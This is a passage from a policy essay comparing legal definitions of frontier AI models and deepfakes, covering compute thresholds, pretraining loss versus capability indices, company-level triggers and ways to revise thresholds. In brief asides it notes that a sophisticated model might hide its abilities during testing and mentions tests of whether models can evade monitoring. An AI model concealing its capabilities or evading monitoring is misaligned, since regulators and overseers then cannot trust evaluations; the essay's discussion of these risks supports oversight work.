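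A sensible budget written into a statute would soon be out of date as tokens get cheaper. AISI proposes raising the budget until the score stops rising, which gives a better measurement but costs more. The method also works better on some tasks than others. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, but on cyber and programming tasks, scores were often still rising when testers stopped.

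#### Who runs the tests, and when

Developers learn a model's abilities only after training, and they run most of the tests and choose many of the dangers to test for. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' own safety frameworks specify intolerable capabilities in advance. One way to test for such capabilities is to have novices simulate the steps of an attack with and without the model, and measure how much the model helps. A company whose model is near a legal threshold would have a reason to test less thoroughly, and Lenhart and colleagues add that a sophisticated model might hide what it can do.

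Outside evaluators depend on the companies for access. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with far more access than outsiders usually get. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. A court deciding whether a law covered a model would need to see such evidence, at least in private.

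The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers over models took effect in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. Until there are enough outside evaluators, the Commission will often have to rely on evidence from the companies it regulates.

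### Pretraining loss and capability indices

Pretraining loss is available earlier than a capability score. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning, so a lower figure is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. His proposal was voluntary, but legislators could also use loss to define a frontier model. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

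Kaplan replied in December that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026) reports the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the table applies two hypothetical legal thresholds to them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Covered at a loss of 0.89 or lower | Covered at a score of 140 or higher |
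|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The two lines cover no models in common. The loss line covers GPT-4.5 and leaves out o3, which scored 12 points higher. Loss and score also diverge among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

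凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises two further objections from Kaplan. A lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, so a limit would be very easy to evade. A limit on pretraining alone would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

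A fixed loss threshold would also go out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's measure of pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and Anthropic uses different data and units, so a law would need a common test set that no developer had trained on.

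An index of benchmarks also has weaknesses as a legal measure. It uses a statistical method from educational testing, which can rank pupils who sat different papers as long as the papers share some questions. A model therefore needs results on only some of the benchmarks to get a score, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of outside notes, explains. But equal gaps on the scale need not mean equal gaps in ability, and Lewis (2026) makes this objection to every current measure in *General capability*. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, according to a companion page, *Epoch AI*, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the 149 for o3. The result is still believable because o1 also far outscored GPT-4o on public science and mathematics questions.

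For a regulator, the index is the better measure of what a finished model can do, and loss is useful mainly as an early warning. Kaplan would combine an index-like score with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Regulating the company

That last measure describes a company more than any one model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that laws on frontier AI should apply to the largest developers as companies, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Many risks come from how a company works, including its security, its experiments and its internal use of models it never sells. A company-level law covers all of this, and no one has to decide which model crossed a threshold.

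Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations strengthens the case for a company-level trigger. Such a trigger would have covered all of them, because Anthropic would plainly qualify as one of the largest developers. It would also avoid a separate dispute about each new version of a model.

Others have since suggested what such companies could report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every use of its chips, so that auditors can see how much compute goes into making models more capable. They warn that companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic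 method, but think further checks could keep the error to about 6%. A law would still need a simpler figure to decide which companies it covers.

That figure can miss a small company with a strong model, such as DeepSeek, and distillation makes such cases more likely. A spending trigger also covers a large retailer that spends heavily on AI for its warehouses, unless the law defines which spending counts. Writing that definition would bring back the question of what a frontier model is. SB 53 gets part of the benefit by reserving its strictest duties for developers with high revenue, but a company must first have trained a model above the compute threshold.

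### Combining tests

Most real definitions combine conditions, and their scope depends heavily on whether the drafter joins them with "and" or "or". Suppose one law covers content that is both made by AI and likely to deceive, while another covers content that meets either condition. The three clips of the mayor show how much the two laws differ in what they cover.

| Clip | Made by AI | Likely to deceive | "And" law | "Or" law |
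|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon cartoon | Yes | No | Not covered | Covered |
| Cheese video, reposted without the satire account's name | Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Real fire-drill footage with a false caption | No | Yes | Not covered | Covered |

The "and" law protects the cartoonist but misses the caption, which may be the most harmful of the three items. The prosecution also has to prove both conditions, so a defendant can escape by defeating either one. Minnesota's election law and the EU's definition of a deep fake both take this form. The "or" law misses nothing in the table, but it would be far too broad for a ban, and courts have already rejected narrower bans.

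Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" also determines how its scope changes as technology improves. If a law covers only content that is both AI-made and convincing, it will cover more AI content as generators improve, and eventually almost all of it, but never content that AI didn't make. A law on models can instead come to cover less. If it requires both 10^26 operations and a high capability score, strong models will fall outside its scope as better algorithms let developers train them with less compute. A law that requires either one would still cover those models, but it would also cover large models with low scores.

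A presumption is a third option, and it works best when one test is easy to apply and the other is accurate. The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations is an example, because operations are easy to count and the provider, who has the best evidence about the model, bears the burden of producing it.

Legislators would find it harder to use a presumption against speakers, at least in the US. A state might presume that a lifelike AI video of a candidate is deceptive unless its maker proves otherwise. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make people prove that their speech was lawful to get a tax exemption. In *Ashcroft*, the Court saw "serious constitutional difficulties" in a defence that made the speaker prove that an image was lawful. A frontier developer that has to file test results has a much weaker objection, although it might still argue that a duty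 to publish is compelled speech.

### Duties beforehand and liability afterwards

Technical triggers may suit duties placed on makers in advance, while perception tests may suit liability for a particular use afterwards. A company that builds a video generator cannot know how viewers will perceive each clip, but it always knows that AI made the clip. A court judging one published clip can consider its caption, its audience and perhaps a survey. The Center for Data Innovation draws a similar line between frontier-model laws and laws on discrimination and surveillance, which depend on how people use a system.

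The record mostly supports this. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies its realism test after someone has published an image, whereas the EU requires providers to mark all output beforehand. The clear mismatches have worked poorly. California's AB 2655 would have made platforms predict how a reasonable viewer would react to each reported post, and the EU's exception for obvious chatbots made providers guess so much that the Commission has narrowed it to a few settings.

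The robocall rule is a counterexample. It imposes liability after the event for a particular use, yet it uses a technical test, whether the voice is artificial. This works because the harm is an unwanted automated call, which a listener suffers whether or not the voice is convincing. The choice of test therefore depends on the harm as well as the timing.

Capability tests are best suited to the period after a model exists but before the company releases it. Once a model has caused harm, its compute and test scores are not much use as legal thresholds, yet SB 53 limits incident reports to frontier models. Proxies for danger make sense while the danger is uncertain, but after an incident the damage itself is evidence of danger, and the law could reasonably require any developer to report it.

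### Keeping a definition current

Any test legislators choose will need revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised them to provide for replacing the metric itself if necessary, as well as changing its value. Existing methods of revision differ in who may make the change and how soon it becomes binding.

Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states have three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The changes are binding and apply to everyone. The Commission has so far left the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

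The yearly recommendations under SB 53 are not binding until the Legislature acts on them. This causes delay, and if efficiency improves sixfold a year, even a one-year delay matters a great deal.

The European Commission can rewrite its guidelines, including the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, without a legislative procedure. Lenhart and colleagues think this flexibility reduces certainty, and they doubt that even guidelines can keep up with the field. Courts are also free to ignore the guidelines.

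**Designation** brings models into scope one at a time without changing the general rule, so it suits the exceptional model that reaches high capability with little compute, provided that someone notices it.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a definition based on the capabilities these laws are meant to address and update it regularly in consultation with industry. People who can test models would then write the definition, and developers would not have to follow several state ones. However, the agency would control a boundary that the companies it consults have an interest in moving. An express grant of that power would probably survive *Loper Bright*, under which courts must still respect a lawful delegation. Developers would need some protection against changes in the middle of a training run, perhaps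 by applying the version in force when the run began.

The quality of the updates would depend on the tests, which are currently the weak part of the scheme. A federal body would do better to keep a compute threshold for duties during training and use capability tests to add or remove individual models after training, much as European law allows. This is less elegant than a single definition, but it does not require a reliable measure of general ability, which nobody has.

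### The five kinds of definition compared

The table rates each kind of legal definition on fit to the harm, simplicity, advance knowledge, outside verification and stability over time. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above, and the company-level row assumes a trigger based on spending or revenue.

| Definition | Fit to the harm | Simplicity | Known in advance | Outsiders can verify | Stability |
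|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | Good for deception, poor for crude sexual fakes | Fair: plain words, but each clip is a new question | Poor | Good: anyone can watch the clip, though viewers may disagree | Poor: covers more as fakes improve |
| Provenance | Fair: includes harmless AI content and misses fakes made with older tools | Good for generated content, poor for edited photos | Good for makers of generators | Fair: a mark is strong evidence, a missing mark is weak | Good, except where "standard" editing changes |
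| Training compute | Fair in 2023, now poor | Good, apart from disputes over what counts | Good | Fair: cloud providers can check, the public cannot | Poor: covers more ordinary models and misses strong ones |
| Capability | Good where a test exists for the danger | Poor: the score depends on tools and budget | Poor: scores come after training | Poor at present: developers hold most of the evidence | Fair: a relative bar rises with the leaders, and an absolute one covers ever more models |
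| Company-level | Fair: includes internal use and misses small developers with strong models | Good | Good | Good for revenue, fair for spending on AI | Fair: growing budgets bring in more companies |
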